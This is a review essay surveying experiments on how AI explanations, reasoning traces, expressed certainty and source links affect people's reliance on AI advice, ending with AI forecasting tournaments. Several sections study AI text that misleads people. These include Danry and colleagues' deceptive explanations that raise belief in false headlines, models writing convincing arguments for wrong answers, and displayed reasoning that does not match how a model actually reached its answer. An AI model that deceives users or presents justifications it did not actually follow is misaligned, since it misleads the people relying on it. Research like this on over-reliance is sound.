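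The experiment is too small to be conclusive. The evidence on recovery comes from only four questions, which the researchers chose because the model had answered them wrongly. If one or two of the explanations contained an obvious slip, the recovery rate could be much higher than it would be for other errors. The recovery rates were 38 out of 80 decisions in one group and 22 out of 80 in the other. Cohen and colleagues report follow-up comparisons between the groups for accuracy but not for recovery, and they print the same test statistic for both measures, which is probably a mistake. The participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, and the researchers required good English but did not test it. A clear explanation may have helped some of them understand the question itself, which is a different benefit from exposing errors.

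### When the words don't match the task

Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with picture puzzles from a set called RAVEN. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver chooses the panel that completes the pattern. The researchers picked hard puzzles and again arranged for the AI to be right on six out of ten. They divided 100 students into five groups, one of which worked without AI.

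Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Students with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw, but the groups with AI did not differ significantly. Students who read a language model's explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 75.8% for students who saw probabilities. The explanation group recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, and the probability group from 37.5%. Neither difference was significant, though the difference in recovery was close.

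A written explanation of a picture puzzle is much like the written directions in the maze experiment. The reader has to match each phrase to a shape in the grid before she can tell whether it is true, whereas an argument about an LSAT question uses the same words as the question. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the puzzle experiment didn't use the same AI in every group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised program produced the probabilities. That program often spread its probabilities over several answers, so people could see when an answer was uncertain. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to wrong LSAT answers, which may be why its probabilities were of little use to the students.

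A simple rule would have given the right answer 69.5% of the time, more often than any group of students did. The rule was to take the AI's answer when the AI gave its top option a much higher probability than the next one, and otherwise to keep the student's answer. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the responses of students who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people. But the result suggests that these students could have gained more by using the probabilities consistently.

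In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered each question three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved students' accuracy and the explanation improved their confidence, but neither improved both. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the explanations, but its results are another reason not to judge explanations by users' own reports.

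### Facts, sources and contradictions

Language models usually add a paragraph of supporting detail when they answer a factual question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how this detail affects people's reliance on the answer, and whether links to sources have a different effect. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

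The questions were deliberately difficult. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered any given question correctly. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones, which is why discernment starts below zero.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
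| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as Bansal and colleagues had found. The increase was slightly larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. People who saw sources followed right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the rate at which people followed wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

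The participants' ratings suggest that they could not recognise a bad explanation by reading it. When there were no links, they rated how well the explanations justified the answers at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, reducing the rate from 65% with nothing attached to 28%. A user who could have asked Theta for its evidence might therefore lose her best chance of finding the error.

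Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that readers could find without looking anything up. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

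This comparison is less secure than the one for sources because the contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the explanations, so the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. The result is also only mildly encouraging, since about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. An easy check helps only the readers who make it. An unreliable system could give the analyst the same figures, which lead to 78%, and still predict that a model will pass 90%, and many readers might not notice.

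### Do people open the sources?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, participants opened a source about a quarter of the times Theta provided links. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Careful people are more likely to open links and may also do better without them, so the sources may not explain all of this difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

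Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that, because so few people read the sources, the links may have helped more through the sources' credibility than through their content. But credibility can't be the whole explanation. If the links had only made Theta look more credible, people should also have followed its wrong answers more often, but they followed them less often. At least some participants must have used the sources or noticed something about them that cast doubt on the answer.

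Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to open two short documents that the model had used, without leaving the window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

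People opened far more of the evidence than in studies that used outside links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues report that 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources, and about 7% did in a study with health questions. Convenience is a likely reason, but participants may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia.

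Explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. In the group without a proper explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. But those two groups were no worse at judging the advice.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.37 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 0.39 |
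| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.37 |

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can easily see the evidence. This is reasonable, since the explanations referred to specific passages in the documents, and some participants said they had found errors by comparing the explanations with those passages. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The task also made it easy to reject the AI. Participants could either use its verdict or choose to "do more research", which didn't require them to do any research or work out the right answer.

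In pilot sessions, when the researchers asked people whether a claim was true, they read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Outside an experiment, people who have the relevant documents in front of them may not need the explanation.

People who are given evidence may also be unable to judge it. The researchers left out source names so that opinions of the sources would not affect the results, and told participants to treat all of the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess where the documents came from, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. Numbers can make a passage easier to check, but without a source they are as easy to invent as any other claim. Participants who trusted the AI less reported using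 the evidence more, although the relationship was weak. The users who most needed to check the AI's advice may therefore have been the least likely to do so.

### Risk scores and diagnoses

Doctors and judges rarely have a document that shows whether advice is right. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a simulated radiology task and a game called Coloured Trails. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Explanations did not reduce the errors it caused and sometimes increased them, but people finished faster. A hospital might value the time saved if diagnoses were no worse. But faster decisions could also mean that people were relying on the explanation instead of examining the scan themselves.

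A judge may be able to check a risk score's inputs but not its forecast. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how the tool assigns whole-number weights to a list of risk factors and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6. One score is for the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and the other is for the risk of a new crime. A lawyer who finds a mistake in the defendant's record can have it corrected and the scores recalculated, but a correct calculation still doesn't show whether the defendant will return for trial.

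The judge also receives a colour-coded chart, a form of suggestive guidance that turns the scores into a recommendation, from release without special conditions to much stricter measures. A score can be accurate while the chart is too harsh or too lenient, because the chart also depends on how much risk a court should accept. An explanation of the score doesn't help with that question. As with a refused loan, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right if the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

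*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* is about how judges respond to counterfactual explanations of this tool, which describe a change to the facts that would have led to a different output. For example, the defendant's score would be lower if he had one conviction fewer. The title's question is a sensible objection, since the judge has to decide about the defendant's actual record. A counterfactual shows how sensitive the score is to one factor, and could reveal that a single doubtful entry made the difference, but it gives no evidence that the score is right. In this respect it is closer to the weights of the flat-price model than to a line through a maze.

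### From puzzles to forecasts

Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their account applies to decisions with inherent uncertainty. In their mazes, a line through a wall always meant that the suggested exit was wrong, and a clear line meant that it was right. A forecast is less closely tied to its rationale, which makes checking less useful. Suppose the analyst finds that the best test score is 56%, not 54%. The trend then reaches 80% instead of 78%, which is still well short of 90%, so the mistake gives little reason to reject the forecast.

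The reverse is more worrying, because a bad forecast can have a rationale with no visible errors. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that readers follow 60% of bad forecasts when they see no rationale, and that a checkable rationale reduces this to 30% when it contains an error that they can find. If only a quarter of bad forecasts have such an error, readers will still follow

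0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60% = 52.5%

of them. If every bad forecast had a findable error, as in the mazes, the figure would be 30%. Now suppose that correct details in the other rationales also make readers more confident, so that they follow 70% of those bad forecasts instead of 60%. The total becomes

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 60%

and the rationale has not reduced over-reliance at all.

The conditions that encouraged people to check the AI's advice on mazes are also weaker in forecasting. Participants in the maze experiments had just practised with immediate feedback and could learn what the AI's errors looked like. Their bonus depended on an answer that was already right or wrong when they gave it. A forecasting analyst may wait a year for any reward, and luck will affect it.

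The experiments are more informative about the parts of a rationale that she can check today. If she has to search a long report for the 54%, she may not bother, just as most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. Showing the relevant row of the table beside the sentence that uses it would make the check almost as easy as opening a box in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test this without waiting for forecasts to resolve, by putting a wrong figure in some rationales, varying how easy the correct figure is to find, and counting how many readers find the mistake.

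## Experiments with persuasive explanations from language models

A language model can also defend a bad forecast using only correct facts, which leaves the reader no wrong figure to find. It writes by repeatedly adding words that fit the text so far, so if the text already contains an answer, it tends to continue with reasons for that answer. For example, a model can justify the analyst's 10% by pointing out that the trend only reaches 78% by the deadline, but if asked to justify 60% from the same figures, it can argue that scores often jump when a company releases a new model.

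Researchers have used language models to write the explanations they test. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" after a statement. This gave them arguments for both the right and the wrong verdict.

Some newer models work through a question at length in a reasoning trace before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which models did not always follow the reasoning they displayed. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be only summaries of the traces.

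Readers can't easily tell a model's actual reasoning from a justification written later. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces, but for 83% of the explanations that a second model had written afterwards to defend the first model's answer.

### Neutral, persuasive and extreme wording

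In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive wording leads to worse decisions. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether people in an American census earned more than a certain amount. The other half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person, such as education or study time, and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o based on the same facts. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

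The researchers asked GPT-4o to write the extreme version in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies. One person in the census, a 28-year-old executive, worked 28 hours a week and had made large gains on investments. The neutral explanation listed reasons to expect a high income and acknowledged her short hours. The extreme one described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and called the short hours a strategic choice. The three versions were similar in average length.

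Marusich and colleagues predicted before collecting data that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate. The results did not support this. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase for the mildly persuasive version narrowly missed significance. Reliance did not rise further with the extreme version and seemed to fall back. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found that version convincing.

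The "neutral" explanations were neutral only in tone, since they still gave reasons to believe the prediction. The explanation about the executive even listed her marriage as a possible sign of financial stability. People may therefore respond more to being given reasons at all than to how forcefully they are worded.

The experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of two percentage points in people's accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following both its right and its wrong predictions five percentage points more often would raise people's accuracy by only two points. With 80 people in each group and 20 predictions per person, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone.

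Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones. In the groups with explanations, much of the increase in reliance seemed to come from people following wrong predictions, which would mean that discernment fell. This would fit persuasive overload, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and report no statistical test of the decline. Participants in the two persuasive groups also outperformed the AI less often than those in the other two groups (23% against 31%), but the differences between the groups were not significant.

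As with most forecasts, participants could check the inputs more easily than the conclusion. They could use the table to confirm that a student had never failed a class and had missed only two days of school, but not that the student would pass.

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by the time the results appeared. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences in tone between the three versions. They expect people would respond in much the same way but did not test this.

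### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model had answered an exam or trivia question correctly. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and the rest with no reasons.

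Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who is guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference.

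These scores are low partly because each answer came with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", which the researchers varied regardless of whether the answer was right. In a separate experiment with the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could get little of it from the explanations.

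Steyvers and colleagues' results are fairly clear evidence that extra text can raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. However, most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the exam subjects. Someone with that knowledge might have found mistakes in a longer explanation that did not appear in a shorter one.

### Sounding certain

The phrases about certainty also strongly affected people's confidence. For all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, confidence was highest when the model was described as sure, lower when it was described as "somewhat sure", and lowest when it was described as not sure.

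This effect could be useful if the wording matched the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy than with the usual explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its probabilities, so the result is a simulation of how people would respond to one.

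Even in the simulation, participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They still had to know a better answer to correct a doubtful one. The analyst may benefit more from honest wording, because she can move partway towards a doubtful forecast.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how expressed certainty affects whether people accept an answer. Each of 68 participants saw a language model's answers to six factual questions. The reasoning behind each answer was either sound or flawed, and ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing uncertainty, or neither.

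| Feature of the reasoning | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Certain sentence | 96% |
| No sentence about certainty | 91% |
| Uncertain sentence | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

One sentence about certainty made at least as much difference as an error in the reasoning. A model's text can make people either more or less accepting.

But lower acceptance was not necessarily an improvement. In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed version of its reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the right conclusion. A participant who rejected the answer because of the mistake would have been wrong. If the other questions worked the same way, the experiment could not measure how well participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones, only how often they accepted them.

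Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it at once, others after a short delay, and others only if they pressed a button. The timing had no significant effect on acceptance, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Companies often present an AI's displayed reasoning as a form of transparency. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how it affects users who know something the AI doesn't. In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted whether job candidates would be hired. They made each prediction alone, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation.

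For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three factors. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

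| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra information, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups used their extra information, but those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often and their accuracy improved less. This was partly because reasoning had already made them slightly more accurate in the first phase, when the AI had the same information as they did and was better than they were, so they had less room to improve. The smaller gain therefore overstates any harm to their final decisions.

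Extensive reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did, which suggests that longer text does not always persuade people more. Steyvers and colleagues did find that longer explanations raised confidence, but their shortest version gave no reasons, whereas Chen and colleagues' brief version contained a complete argument. Perhaps extra length stops influencing people once they have seen one plausible line of reasoning.

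The result matters for forecasting because private knowledge is one of the best reasons to change a forecast. If the analyst knows that a company is about to release a much better model and the AI system doesn't, she should give less weight to its 10% forecast. A convincing account of past scores could lead her to give her own information too little weight, even if she knows what the system left out.

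Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining Too Much?* that showing people an AI's reasoning can raise their trust without improving their performance. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions, with help from an AI that was right on five of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got an average of 6.18 questions right, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11. The summary group trusted the AI more, and both groups thought they had got about eight right.

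Cohen and colleagues' much smaller LSAT experiment had found a large gain from a model's explanations, perhaps because an explanation written to justify one of the options is more useful than a summary of how a model reached its answer.

Participants who saw a full reasoning trace did significantly worse, averaging 5.46. The lower score can't be attributed to the length of the traces alone, because the full traces came from a different model and participants had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored equally, but the traces may still have differed in quality, and some participants may have decided without looking at the answer.

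Palod and colleagues came closer to measuring discernment. They gave 125 people, 25 per group, difficult problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but were unlikely to solve most of the problems. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
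|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning traces led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so discernment rose as much as it did with two-sided arguments. This result doesn't fit their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve discernment.

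Neither reading is secure, because the main results include no significance tests. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two discernment scores has a standard error of about 0.10. The largest difference in the table is only about 1.5 times that.

Participants were also more likely to accept an answer when they found its trace helpful (87%) than when they did not (36%). They may have looked for faults in the reasoning. But as with the share-price explanations that Gönül and colleagues tested, they may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

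### Arguments on both sides

If a model can argue for any answer, one remedy might be to have it argue both for and against each one. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how arguments affect people who already have a good idea of the right answer. They collected 3,000 ratings of possible answers to common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private (a bedroom). For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o argued for and against both the right answer and a wrong one. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

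The table averages the results for the two sets of questions.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, even though the questions required no special knowledge, while arguments for right answers had the opposite effect. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers may start to doubt an obvious fact when they see someone argue that it is plausible. The rating scale could also have contributed, since the arguments defended each answer as plausible, and "plausible" was the label for a rating of only 3.

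People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw no arguments. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with the same questions, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap.

Two-sided arguments thus narrowed the difference between right and wrong answers in this experiment, while discernment rose in Palod and colleagues' experiment. This may be because people already knew most of the common-sense answers, so the arguments mainly introduced doubt. They knew much less about the exam problems, so an argument could give them useful information.

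The results of the two experiments are more similar when two-sided arguments are compared with one-sided arguments for the answer. Two-sided arguments did somewhat better in both, although the difference in Palod and colleagues' experiment could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a designer who has already decided to show an argument should consider adding the opposing case, but it doesn't show that a two-sided argument is better than no argument.

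The opposing case would help the analyst most if it included something she didn't already know. For example, a note that scores often jump after a major release gives her a reason to look for upcoming releases. Generic doubts, such as that trends can change, would help her no more than a standing disclaimer.

### Explanations for wrong verdicts

Danry and colleagues measured how much more a wrong AI verdict influences people when it comes with an explanation. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

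Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The researchers call these explanations deceptive, but a mistaken model could write the same text. They selected the explanations for quality, so unfiltered ones might have been less convincing.

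Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the scale may have favoured the deceptive explanations. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings tend to be on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations can shift them further even if they are no more convincing.

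Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when their reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict, but this effect was not significant for true headlines. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, but they may have overestimated their knowledge.

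The paper seems to mislabel at least one of its trivia statements. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results above are for news headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

### When several AI advisers agree

A user who doubts one AI system can ask others. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied the effect of consulting several AI advisers. Their 348 participants predicted incomes, repeat offences and the outcomes of speed dates. Each participant made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then predicted again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

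People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. They relied too heavily on the advice when the advisers largely agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding which advice to follow.

Following a consensus can be sensible, however. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, then on a yes-or-no question

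chance that all three are right = 0.7³ ≈ 0.34

chance that all three are wrong = 0.3³ ≈ 0.03

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they are right about 0.34 / 0.37 ≈ 93% of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. The advisers in the experiment had learned from overlapping data, so their errors were probably not independent.

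Three language models might give an analyst similar forecasts because the evidence is strong, or because they all relied on the same out-of-date test result. She can't tell which from the advice alone. If each model also writes its own explanation, the different wording could make the forecasts look more independent than they are.

The models' predictions, not Tsuchiya and Baba, determined which participants saw agreement on which cases. Models are more likely to agree on cases with obvious features, so some of the apparent effects of consensus may come from differences between the cases.

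### Persuasion, discernment and fatigue

Persuasive overload differs from fatigue. A tired reader may accept the advice to save effort, ignore it, or choose at random. The experiments differed in whether they measured acceptance, discernment or effort.

| Experiment | Acceptance or belief | Telling right from wrong | Effort or fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | How often people followed the AI | Exploratory analysis | Decision times, also exploratory |
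| Steyvers and colleagues | Confidence in answers | Yes | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers accepted | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Agreement with the AI | Indirectly, from use of extra information | – |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Trust ratings | Indirectly, from test scores | Reported workload |
| Palod and colleagues | Answers accepted | Yes | – |
| Palta and colleagues | Plausibility ratings | Yes | – |
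| Danry and colleagues | Changes in belief | Indirectly, from the effect of wrong verdicts | – |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Reliance on advice | Yes | Confusion when advisers disagreed |

There is good evidence that explanations can make people more accepting, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for factual questions. The evidence on discernment is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues' results on length fit persuasive overload best, while Palod and colleagues' figures suggest better discernment with every type of explanation. None of these experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation while keeping it equally persuasive, so they can't show that people accepted more *because* they were given more explanation than they could check.

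There is little sign that people were simply tired. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how demanding the task had been, and the average ratings did not differ significantly, at 44 out of 100 with answers only, 45 with full reasoning traces and 46 with summaries. The two groups shown reasoning took 8 to 16 minutes longer on average, but they also had to answer extra questions about it after every problem.

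Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, and their times varied widely. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, but the words appeared at an average of about 16 per second, several times faster than most people read, so the recorded times probably include some reading. The extreme explanations were about as long as the others, so length alone doesn't explain the delay. People may have found the inflated language harder to follow, or they may have paused to think of objections to it.

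## Studies of people forecasting world events and AI progress

Nobody can look up the outcome of a future election, war or product release, as they could the answer to a puzzle or exam question. The harm a persuasive rationale does therefore depends on how accurate the forecast is. By late 2026, the best AI systems predicted world events over the next few months about as well as very good human forecasters. A person of ordinary forecasting skill would probably do better by accepting all of these systems' forecasts without examining them than by rejecting most of them.

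### How accurate AI forecasters are

The most reliable evidence comes from live tournaments, in which forecasters submit their answers before anyone knows the outcome. Backtests are less reliable because they test a system on events that have already happened, and its training data or web search results may include the answers.

Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, held one for AI systems from January to April 2026. The 173 systems answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten experienced human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, did the same for the leading AI systems, and compared the teams on a scale where zero means that they were equally accurate. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either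 team could be the more accurate one. The AI team scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025.

Individually, nine of the ten Pros still earned more points than every AI system. But on 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and machines, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its questions cover only about four months.

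The results of another live test, ForecastBench, are disputed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, claimed in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical correction for difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where people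 and AI systems answered the same questions in the same months.

Dominus (2026) instead compared forecasters with market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is itself a probability forecast. By 11 August, the test had covered 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none had done better. If this is right, a system could add pages of reasoning to a market price without improving it, and a reader might credit the reasoning for the price's accuracy. But many questions people want to ask have no market, so the system has to produce the number itself.

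### What the reader receives

The blogger Scott Alexander tried one of these systems for his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, how likely the US rate of respiratory infections such as the common cold was to halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a probability of 7%, with four paragraphs of reasons and a list of 212 sources. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

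The system described success as requiring several conditions that all had to be met. Hundreds of viruses cause colds, and fifty years of research have not produced a vaccine. The project's own schedule leaves little time for trials and approval. People may not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to show that the rate has halved.

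Even without checking this rationale, a reader can learn something from it that the number alone would not have revealed. The last reason is about the difficulty of measuring a reduction in colds. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone could demonstrate a real reduction, then a 7% chance of a *demonstrated* halving implies a 14% chance of a real one. A donor who cares about colds rather than how the question resolves should use the higher figure.

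But the rationale doesn't show how the system arrived at 7%. Four steps with a chance of about 51% each would give that result (0.51⁴ ≈ 0.07), as would three near-certain steps and one very unlikely one. The rationale gives no probability for any step, so the reader can't tell which one the forecast depends on or what new evidence should change it.

The system also listed more sources than most people would check. Suppose it had misreported ten of the 212. A reader who opened twenty at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. At two minutes per source, this would take her 40 minutes, eight times as long as the system took to make the forecast. When Kim and colleagues offered people three links, most never opened any. Readers may therefore treat a list of 212 mainly as a sign of effort, which is when persuasive overload is most likely. Nothing in Alexander's account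 shows that this happened to him.

He checked the answer against two other forecasts. Preseen, a rival company's system, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. This agreement makes a large error less likely, but all three forecasts may be based on the same history of failed vaccines.

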